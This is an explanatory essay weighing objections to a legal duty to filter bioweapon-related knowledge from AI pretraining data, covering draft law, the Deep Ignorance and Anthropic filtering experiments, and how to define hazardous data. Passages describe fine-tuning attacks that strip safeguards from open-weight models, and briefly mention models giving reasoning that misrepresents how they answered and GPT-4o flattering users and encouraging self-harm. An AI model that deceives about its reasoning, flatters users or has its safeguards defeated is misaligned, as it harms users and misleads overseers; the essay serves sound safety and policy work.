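# Objections to requiring pretraining data filtering by law

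## What a legal duty to filter training data would involve

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected material from the data an AI model learns from, so that the model doesn't learn it. Developers have long filtered out spam, gibberish and duplicate pages because they make a model worse. Critics object to a filtering mandate, a law that would require developers to remove hazardous material. Hazardous material means data that one would expect to help a model give serious assistance with mass-casualty weapons or comparable harm. A typical example is a protocol for making a virus spread more easily. As of December 2026, no such law appears to exist in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom, so the argument is mostly about a hypothetical statute, and each side can assume terms that favor its own case.

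### From raw text to a filtered corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The developer assembles a corpus, the body of text, images, code and other data that the model will learn from, and trains the model to predict the next token, usually a word or part of one. When a prediction is wrong, training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the internal numbers that produce its predictions, to reduce the error. A corpus for a leading model contains trillions of tokens, far more than any staff could read, and much of it comes from the public web. The model picks up most of its information about chemistry or virology at this stage. Later training uses much smaller datasets and mostly shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

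Filtering is attractive because of that order of events. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still contain the information, and a clever prompt or fine-tuning (further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset) may extract it. Removing the material before pretraining should leave less to extract.

Because nobody can read the corpus, the filtering has to be automatic. The basic sequence goes like this:

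1. People with the relevant expertise label a sample of documents as hazardous or harmless, sometimes with another AI model doing the bulk of the labelling under their instructions.
2. The developer uses the labelled sample to train a classifier, a program that scores a document or a token for how likely it is to be hazardous. A list of keywords, such as the names of particular agents and techniques, is a cheaper and cruder substitute. A developer can also combine them, so that the classifier looks only at documents the keywords have caught.
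3. The program scores the whole corpus.
4. The developer sets a threshold and removes whatever scores above it.
5. Pretraining goes ahead on what remains.

Most of this is routine engineering, but the labels and the threshold are matters of judgement. The classifier learns from the labels, not the written policy, so whoever labels the sample decides what "hazardous" means in practice. The threshold sets the trade-off between missing hazardous items and removing harmless ones. A low threshold improves recall, the share of hazardous items that the filter catches, but usually worsens precision, the share of removed items that were hazardous.

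Developers filter data before a training run that can take months and cost a great deal of money. If a developer later discovers that the filter missed something important, it can retrain the model or rely on another safeguard. Because retraining is expensive, filtering is awkward for a regulator to order after a model has been trained.

### The parts of a mandate

A law requiring developers to filter training data would need at least five provisions: a definition of the hazard, a rule for removal, a description of which developers are covered, a way to check compliance, and a penalty. AI laws and bills on other subjects have already needed most of these, and they give some idea of how each might look.

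Existing frameworks help least with defining what must be filtered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine American, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026, found that current US bills identify catastrophic risk by high thresholds, on the order of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Defining harm this way may be adequate for a law about outcomes, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether an old paper on how aerosol particles settle in the lung belongs in a corpus. A filtering mandate needs a definition that can be used to sort documents. Critics say that no workable one exists, because so much of biology and chemistry is dual-use (useful for both legitimate work and serious harm), and they distrust whoever would write it.

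A removal rule would have to specify what share of the dangerous material developers must catch, how much harmless science they may discard, and whether they must remove a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph. Critics object that filtering would cause errors either way, deleting useful research if the rule is strict and leaving dangerous passages in if it is lax.

Legislators have more practice at deciding which developers to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety code for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. They also warned, in a statement that accompanies the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within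 a few years. Critics object that a law covering many developers would burden small firms that cannot afford the work. They also object that a law covering only a few developers, or only domestic ones, would miss open-weight models made elsewhere, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

Regulators usually check compliance by demanding documents and examining the model. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to do both since August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin on data regulation. Neither method is well suited to a filtering duty, because the documents are the company's own account of what it did, and a finished model contains no record of what its developer left out. This is the basis for the objection that outsiders could not verify compliance.

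A legal duty to filter training data would need a definition of a violation as well as a penalty. EU fines on providers of general-purpose models run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A pending American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). If each hazardous document that gets through the filter counts as a violation, any company that trains on the web is in breach from the first day. If only failing to run a filter counts, a company with a poor filter and good records complies. Drafters would presumably lean towards the second definition, since the first is close to a ban, but the law would then reward paperwork. This could create false assurance, meaning confidence in a model's safety that a compliance record does not justify.

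Another objection is that filtering the training data may not make a model safe, however well the five provisions are drafted. A model can still piece dangerous knowledge together from harmless sources, look it up while in use, or acquire it through further training.

### Filtering, disclosing, and keeping risk acceptable

"Requiring filtering" can mean imposing a duty to filter, a duty to disclose, or a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Under a duty to disclose, a company must say whether and how it filtered, but it may choose not to filter. Under a duty to reduce risk, it may use filtering or any other method that works. These duties are easy to confuse, particularly because a single law can contain more than one of them.

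The EU already requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained on. The standard documentation form also covers how the developer curated its datasets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer could complete that form truthfully without having removed any hazardous content.

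Legislators currently prefer acceptable-risk duties. Two proposals of this kind would apply regardless of what was in a model's training data. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

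A law could require a company to filter its training data, keep risk acceptable, or disclose its precautions, and a company could meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Suppose Company A runs an excellent filter, but a capability test (a test of what the finished model can do) shows that the model can still coach a novice through most of a dangerous procedure. Company A has met a duty to filter, but would fail a duty to keep risk acceptable if it released the model anyway. Company B filters nothing, but it keeps its model on its own servers, screens every question and answer, and persuades the regulator that little risk remains. It would meet the duty to keep risk acceptable but fail the duty to filter. Company C takes no precautions and says so publicly, which satisfies only a duty to disclose.

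So an objection that is decisive against one of these duties may barely apply to another. Hazardous text is hard to define, which is a severe problem for a duty to filter. It hardly matters for a duty to disclose, since each company can report what it removed under its own definition. A duty to keep risk acceptable instead requires defining how much risk is acceptable, which is not obviously easier.

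### Where the law stands in December 2026

No EU, US or UK law in force appears to require developers to filter hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data, and no prominent bill seems to propose it. China does set numerical limits on unwanted content in training data. The chairs of the EU code observed in July 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute had no regulation to enforce, and no British filtering bill appears to have emerged since.

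The EU comes closest to a legal duty to filter training data. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including chemical and biological ones. A companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out one way to comply. Under Measure 5.1, companies that sign the Code agree to put appropriate safety mitigations in place, and the first of eight examples is "filtering and cleaning training data". This gives advocates of a mandate limited support, because filtering is one option in a list that also includes monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and releasing it in stages. The Code also illustrates filtering with data that might give a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, rather than with data about weapons.

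The Code is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces its objectives, which state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A provider may show compliance by other means, but it must still meet the duties in the Act itself, and these could indirectly require filtering. Measure 5.1 calls for mitigations that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases its model. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor what people ask or stage their access, and users can remove refusals by fine-tuning. The AI Office might therefore argue that filtering is one of the few appropriate mitigations left for a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model. This is a possible reading of the text, but nothing suggests that the Office has adopted it.

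The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but kept the August 2026 date, according to the law firm Cooley. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

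In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four obligations common to all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. Filtering is not one of the four. Recent history doesn't favour adding it either, since the more prescriptive proposals have tended to be dropped and the laws that passed are mostly modest ones that mirror what companies already do. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their laws before finalising them, though Illinois kept it. A rule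 about the contents of training data would regulate engineering more closely than either the shutdown or the evaluation requirement.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. An earlier discussion draft from two of the same sponsors included similar duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft also contained a three-year preemption clause restricting the states, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws as well, so a state's own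 filtering mandate might not last long.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory rules, but wanted them based on capabilities, with testing and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). The company also backed three bills on biological data: the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act. A spokesperson said they would help keep AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons (Reuters, *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA*, 2026). Judging by their titles, the bills seem to set standards for building and sharing datasets more than limits on what a developer may train on, though a filtering clause could fit naturally in a bill of this type. Binding safety legislation had stalled by the end of September.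 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives instead signed an accord on model safety with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The closest the US government has come to this idea is a line in a 2024 report from the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The report suggested criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive chemical and biological data, such as genetic sequences associated with how a pathogen causes disease, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The recommendation had no legal force, though advocates could cite it as official support, and in spirit perhaps it is. It concerned publicly accessible databases on which AI could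 train, so the work would fall on whoever runs the database. A developer that could not download the data would have nothing to filter, but it could keep using any copy it already had.

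## The evidence and arguments for requiring filtering

Advocates of a filtering mandate can cite little existing law, but they can cite experiments. In August 2025 two teams published results from language models they had trained from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. Training matched models is expensive, but it is the cleanest test available because any large difference between the models should come from the missing documents.

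### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the more detailed of the two studies, came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted an open-weight model that knew little about biological threats and that an attacker could not easily teach about them. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

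They built their filter in two stages because it had to process more than 400 million documents. A language model first extracted about 6,000 technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers that an existing dataset marks as relevant to biological threats. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of those terms and passed without further checks. The rest went to a classifier trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples to separate threat-related papers from general biology. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. That percentage should be lower for a bigger model trained on the same text, since the computation for filtering depends on the size of the corpus.

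Most of the filtering used keywords alone. For the main stage of pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, the researchers removed every document the keywords caught, 8.42 percent of the total. (They removed whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concerns the removal of individual tokens.) They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, when training concentrates on higher-quality text, and only in the version they called the weak filter. The classifier restored some of the documents the keywords had caught, so this version lost 4.96 percent of its final-stage documents. The strong filter used keywords alone throughout and lost 9.36 percent. The researchers deliberately made both filters err towards removing too much. Every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens.

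To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work, such as which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

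The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice questions, and no better than chance in the other format. They did not do notably worse on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects outside biology. EleutherAI's own summary, *Deep Ignorance*, adds that the strong filter removed slightly more biothreat knowledge than the weak one but also slightly lowered the model's score on a general academic test. The group concluded that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

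For an open-weight model, resistance to tampering is the more important result. The researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related papers for 10,000 parameter updates and about 305 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models gained threat-related knowledge but still ended with less than the unfiltered model had at the start. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed early in the attack, and also when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. Overall, they estimated that filtering outperformed such methods by more than a factor of ten. Circuit breaking did better against one attack, which interferes directly with the model's internal activations while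 it answers multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more for little extra money. They reply that an attacker would run out of data before running out of computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous documents would presumably be harder to collect than proxies. This seems plausible, but they did not test it. EleutherAI therefore describes filtering in terms of tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is for someone with the weights to undo a safeguard, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

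The main negative result is that filtering removed facts from the models but left their ability to use those facts when the prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers and asked them with and without the abstract attached. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking helped, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering, though no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

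The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size, so nobody can tell from these results how a filtered frontier model would behave. The researchers also had an unusually convenient target, because they used an existing benchmark to define what the model should not know. They acknowledge that they did not tackle the problem of drawing that boundary themselves, as a legislature would have to.

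### Anthropic's experiment and a negative result from OpenAI

The second team, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Their paper, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of scoring documents, from a simple search for hazardous names to prompting a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge them. The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used a model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, which scored 0.94.

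Anthropic pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold it selected, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, which is the one-third reduction Anthropic reported. Scores on harmless tests of science, code, prose and general academic knowledge did not drop significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds.

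The effect is real but modest. The filtered model kept two thirds of the measured knowledge, and the unfiltered model did not have much to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as medium-sized, and they leave fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their experiment supports the Deep Ignorance finding that a filter can reduce hazardous knowledge with little loss of other abilities. It provides no evidence on the finding that filtered models resist fine-tuning attacks, which matters more for open-weight models.

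One of their side results should worry anybody drafting a standard, because the classifier that scored best on the test did not work best on the corpus. The team tried using the top scorer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a second check on the documents that the smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents they had used for testing.

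OpenAI had worse results when it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. Its researchers found the filtering ineffective. In a review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suspect that success depends on the details of implementation. This is hard to check because companies often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. O'Brien wrote in an online forum that the positive findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, and called for more public research.

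Casper and colleagues find a pattern in the mixed results. Filtering seems to produce durable safeguards when developers remove material on an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not when they target toxic language, willingness to comply with harmful requests, or a niche scientific topic. Deep Ignorance offers a partial explanation: precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. That explanation doesn't obviously cover the niche topics.

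This pattern is a problem for advocates of a mandate. A law limited to a short list of weapons protocols would be the easiest to define and do the least damage to science, but the current evidence for it is thin. The evidence is better for broad filters, which also remove a good deal of legitimate biology.

All of these experiments tested models' knowledge, not how people use them. The closest evidence about use comes from image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares three generations of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion and finds that the generation with sexual images filtered from its training data was used much less for sexual content. This is only a correlation, and users who wanted such content may have stayed with a different version. Still, the comparison suggests that filtering can change how people use a model after its developer has lost control of it.

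### How expert reviews have judged filtering

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), one of two large international reviews of this evidence, drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for making open-weight models harder to misuse. It also lists many problems. Filtering a web-sized corpus is expensive and error-prone, and it can lower the quality of the remaining data. Internet text comes in many languages, human moderators bring cultural biases to the labels, and whether a document is harmful depends partly on who is reading it and why. The report adds that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data produce particular capabilities.

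The *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that followed a meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes in May 2026, is somewhat more favorable to filtering. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They name shared filters for weapons-related content as a priority for biological and chemical security. They too warn that such work can be expensive and error-prone and is slow to produce results, and they say nobody yet knows which types of capability it works for or how to do it well at scale.

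These endorsements are less independent than they look. Both documents state that filtering makes a model about ten times more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than defences added after pretraining, and both take the figure from Deep Ignorance. Stephen Casper was joint first author of that paper, a member of the writing group for the safety report and a lead writer of the Singapore document. Such overlap is normal in a small field and is no reason to distrust the experts' judgement. But a legislator who reads all three should treat them as roughly one experiment that other experts found credible.

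Newer work provides some separate support. Anthropic and the firm AE Studio tested a method that confines each category of dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model, using filtered models as the benchmark. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, both approaches resisted an attacker who fine-tuned on a small amount of malicious data, while knowledge suppressed after training was easy to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found filtering more resistant than later suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

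Both teams, however, were looking for something better than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the corpus and also trained the model, during pretraining, to be bad at predicting the unwanted text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance as after filtering alone. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one version of a model for vetted virologists and another for the public has to train twice. Anthropic has not used the removable-parts method in any of its products. These results strengthen the case for acting during pretraining but weaken the case for a statute that requires filtering specifically.

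### From a useful technique to a legal duty

If filtering works about as well as the Deep Ignorance team found, developers have a good reason to filter, but a law needs a further reason to give them no choice. The case for a legal requirement has to rely on the works above, and none of them calls for one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one useful component of risk management, and EleutherAI's summary looks forward to more research. Chen and colleagues also hope to inspire research. Casper and colleagues treat governance as outside their scope. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific document.

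The case for requiring filtering rests partly on the premise that safeguards added after training are easy to remove, which Casper and colleagues argue most fully. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. According to the Singapore document, the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A company could comply with a law that only required "safeguards" by training its model to refuse, whereas a filtering mandate would at least require something more durable.

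How much filtering helps depends on who the attackers are. EleutherAI hopes that it will be enough against people who lack data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, that misuse of the largest open models is mostly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Such actors are also the most likely to be able to collect the documents that filtering removed. The two views are compatible, since a group may have plenty of chips and no virologist. Still, filtering would protect best against the attackers who are currently least able to use the most dangerous models.

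Another argument for filtering is that nobody can recall released weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take a model down, as the safety report notes, but copies remain on private machines and reappear elsewhere. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models need a wider margin of safety before release. They offer this as guidance to developers and do not propose a law requiring filtering.

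A fine or lawsuit cannot recall a model's weights once they are released, which is a strong reason for the law to act before release. It is a weaker reason to require filtering in particular, since a compulsory capability test would also come before release. Advocates of a filtering requirement can answer, with some force, that a developer whose model fails the test at the end of training must either retrain it, which is expensive, or keep the weights private. But the developer would know about the test in advance and could decide for itself whether to filter.

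The argument also applies mainly to open-weight models. The exception is a stolen closed model, since whoever held it would have no reason to keep its safeguards. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Filtering would still offer some protection after a theft, which is one reason to want it in closed models too.

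The most general argument for requiring filtering is that the harm falls on outsiders. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had nothing to do with the company that trained it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is the textbook reason for regulating pollution. The company, however, pays for the filter and loses revenue if customers leave because its model is worse at biology. The safety report relays the view that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk management. It adds that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when a third party modifies an open-weight model.

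The Singapore document comes closest to calling for compulsion. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. A filtering mandate would be one way to provide these, as would liability, compulsory insurance or a duty to keep risk acceptable.

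But the same document recommends that companies share their filters for things like bioweapon protocols, because filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such content in its corpus. If that is right, developers have little reason to resist filtering, and a law would matter mostly for careless developers. The externality argument is much stronger for dual-use biology, where developers do lose something by filtering. But the public loses something too, because filtering out virology makes models less useful to medicine, and this weakens the analogy with pollution.

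The last argument is that voluntary filtering leaves gaps. OpenAI reports filtering for gpt-oss, and the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But the public knows very little about filtering for most large language models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or with what effect. Alibaba's technical report on its video model Wan 2.1 covers filtering for sexual content in a single sentence. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could certainly do this kind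 of filtering, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and to worries about copyright.

According to the safety report, companies probably vary in how well they keep voluntary commitments. That is a fair reason to doubt a voluntary system, particularly since one careless developer of open-weight models could undo the others' restraint. But Biderman and her colleagues documented a lack of disclosure. A company that says nothing about its filter may have a good one, a bad one or none, and these cases call for different laws. The secrecy therefore supports a duty to disclose more directly than a duty to filter. Without disclosure, it is also hard to estimate how much hazardous material a filtering mandate would remove beyond what companies already remove.

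## Defining the hazardous material and deciding who defines it

Each company decides for itself what counts as hazardous, so filters would be hard to compare even if every company disclosed its own. OpenAI wrote in its gpt-oss documentation, quoted by Fortune, that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Outsiders can't tell from that phrase whether the company kept a textbook chapter on influenza. A legislature that required filtering would have to define such knowledge, and critics object that it can't because nobody has agreed on a definition.

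People who want dangerous material removed concede much of this. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues write in *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that the lack of a clear definition makes it hard to build strong safeguards that keep models useful for science, and that the boundary between safe and dangerous biology is currently a gradient. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "there's no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", so some developers "make their best guess" and leave out viral data. She was speaking mainly about models trained on biological data such as DNA, but chatbot developers have no official list to follow either.

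A developer can't wait for courts to settle what counts as hazardous material, because its filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents before training starts. Disagreement about a term doesn't always make a law unworkable. Courts have spent centuries working out what "negligence" means, for example, one case at a time.

### Three candidate definitions

The simplest approach is to define the hazard by subject, listing dangerous topics and removing documents about them. The Deep Ignorance filter worked roughly this way. O'Brien and colleagues searched for technical terms and then for resemblance to threat-related papers. Marshall and colleagues propose a much narrower list. They would exclude from training data only a "Catastrophe Avoidance" set, which includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens and detailed guidance on evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies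 run on orders. General methods of virus engineering go into a middle set, for models that only vetted scientists can use. Everything else in biology stays open, including basic facts about risky topics.

Defining hazardous material by subject, however, covers both attack and defence. People who design DNA screening have to write about how somebody might evade it, and a document that helps them improve the checks may help others beat them. A list of dangerous organisms also leaves a gap, because a description of a general laboratory method can be dangerous without naming any organism. Marshall and colleagues wrote some of their test questions without naming one, so that a model couldn't pass by spotting keywords. Their narrow list would spare most of biology, but the earlier review by Casper and colleagues found that the evidence is weakest for filters aimed at niche topics.

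A law could instead define the hazard by source or data type, and exclude whole databases or kinds of record regardless of what any single item contains. Developers of biological models already do this. Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, excluded viral proteins. Both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded material. When researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting other human viruses, which suggests that the missing data had caused its weaker performance.

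This kind of rule is easy to apply to a genome database, where each record carries the name of an organism. It's much harder to apply to the web, where the same protocol may turn up in a thesis, a patent and a forum post. The rule also excludes dual-use material regardless of its benefits. Researchers use viral genomes to design diagnostic tests and vaccines, so a model trained without them is worse at both.

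The remaining option is to define the hazard by measured contribution, so that data counts as hazardous if training on it makes a model noticeably better at something dangerous. This definition comes closest to the law's purpose. The obvious way to measure the contribution is to train matched models with and without the data, as the ESM3 team did. But developers need the answer before a training run, and this method provides it only afterward. The results may also be uneven. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that removing all viral proteins mainly affected one viral family.

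Defining hazardous data by its measured contribution to a capability doesn't solve the dual-use problem either, because the capability itself may be dual-use. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu says researchers would love to design better viruses for gene therapy and viruses that attack only bacteria. She adds that AI methods tend to be general-purpose, so a model that can design a harmless virus may be easy to repurpose for a dangerous one. She would ask how direct the path to harm is and how bad the harm would be, and then "try and draw a line somewhere". An expert panel could sensibly follow that advice, but a developer couldn't program it into a filter.

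### One vaccine paper under each definition

Suppose a team is designing a vaccine against a new coronavirus. It measures how hundreds of mutations in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, change how tightly the virus binds to human cells and how well it escapes antibodies, and it publishes the results. Vaccine designers can use them to target parts of the protein that the virus can't easily change. Somebody who wanted a more transmissible virus could use the same results to choose which mutations to try.

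A broad definition by subject would cover the paper, since it is full of terms such as "transmissibility" and "immune escape". The narrow list in BioTIER might not, because the paper gives no instructions for obtaining a live pathogen and seems to fit the middle set better. But the narrow list also includes assessing the pandemic potential of engineered organisms, and a laboratory-made mutant is arguably an engineered organism, so two careful experts could read the list correctly and still disagree about this paper.

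A definition by data type would probably require removing the table of mutations, because it links changes in a virus to changes in what the virus does. It is less clear whether the rest of the paper should be removed. If the abstract names the most important mutations, removing only the table would leave them in the training data. Removing the whole paper would also remove a readable explanation of how vaccines work.

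Defining hazardous material by its measured effect on a model doesn't settle whether a single paper is hazardous. One document among hundreds of millions is unlikely to change any test score, so the paper would count as harmless on its own. Yet a thousand similar papers might together teach a model something dangerous, and each would be hazardous only in combination with the others.

Work of this kind is valuable. Pannu credits the speed of COVID-19 vaccine design partly to earlier research on the first SARS virus, which had shown that the spike protein was important. But filtering would hinder such work less than this example suggests, because it removes a paper only from a model's training data. A vaccine team could still read the paper in a library or paste it into the model's prompt. Not having a model already trained on the field's research would be an inconvenience, perhaps a serious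 one.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most detailed attempt at a definition. It sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter controls at each successive level. The scheme also appeared in the journal *Science* in February 2026. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of controlling such data.

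| Level | What a model could learn | Example data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | All biological data outside the other levels | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome sequences and protein structures of those viruses | Managed access, activity logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross into new species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Measurements of how viral proteins bind to different animals' tissues | Accredited identity, hardware keys, watermarked data |
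| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Gene sequences annotated with their effects, and transmission rates for different variants | Approval for each use, secure research environments |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses come to exceed natural strains in those respects | Data on variants with demonstrably enhanced transmissibility or virulence | Pre-screening, secure environments with the strictest monitoring |

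In a secure research environment, scientists run their code where the data is stored, and only checked results leave. Britain's OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records. If someone trains a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights should also stay inside the environment.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any. A committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many American research rules, these would bind private laboratories as well as government-funded ones.

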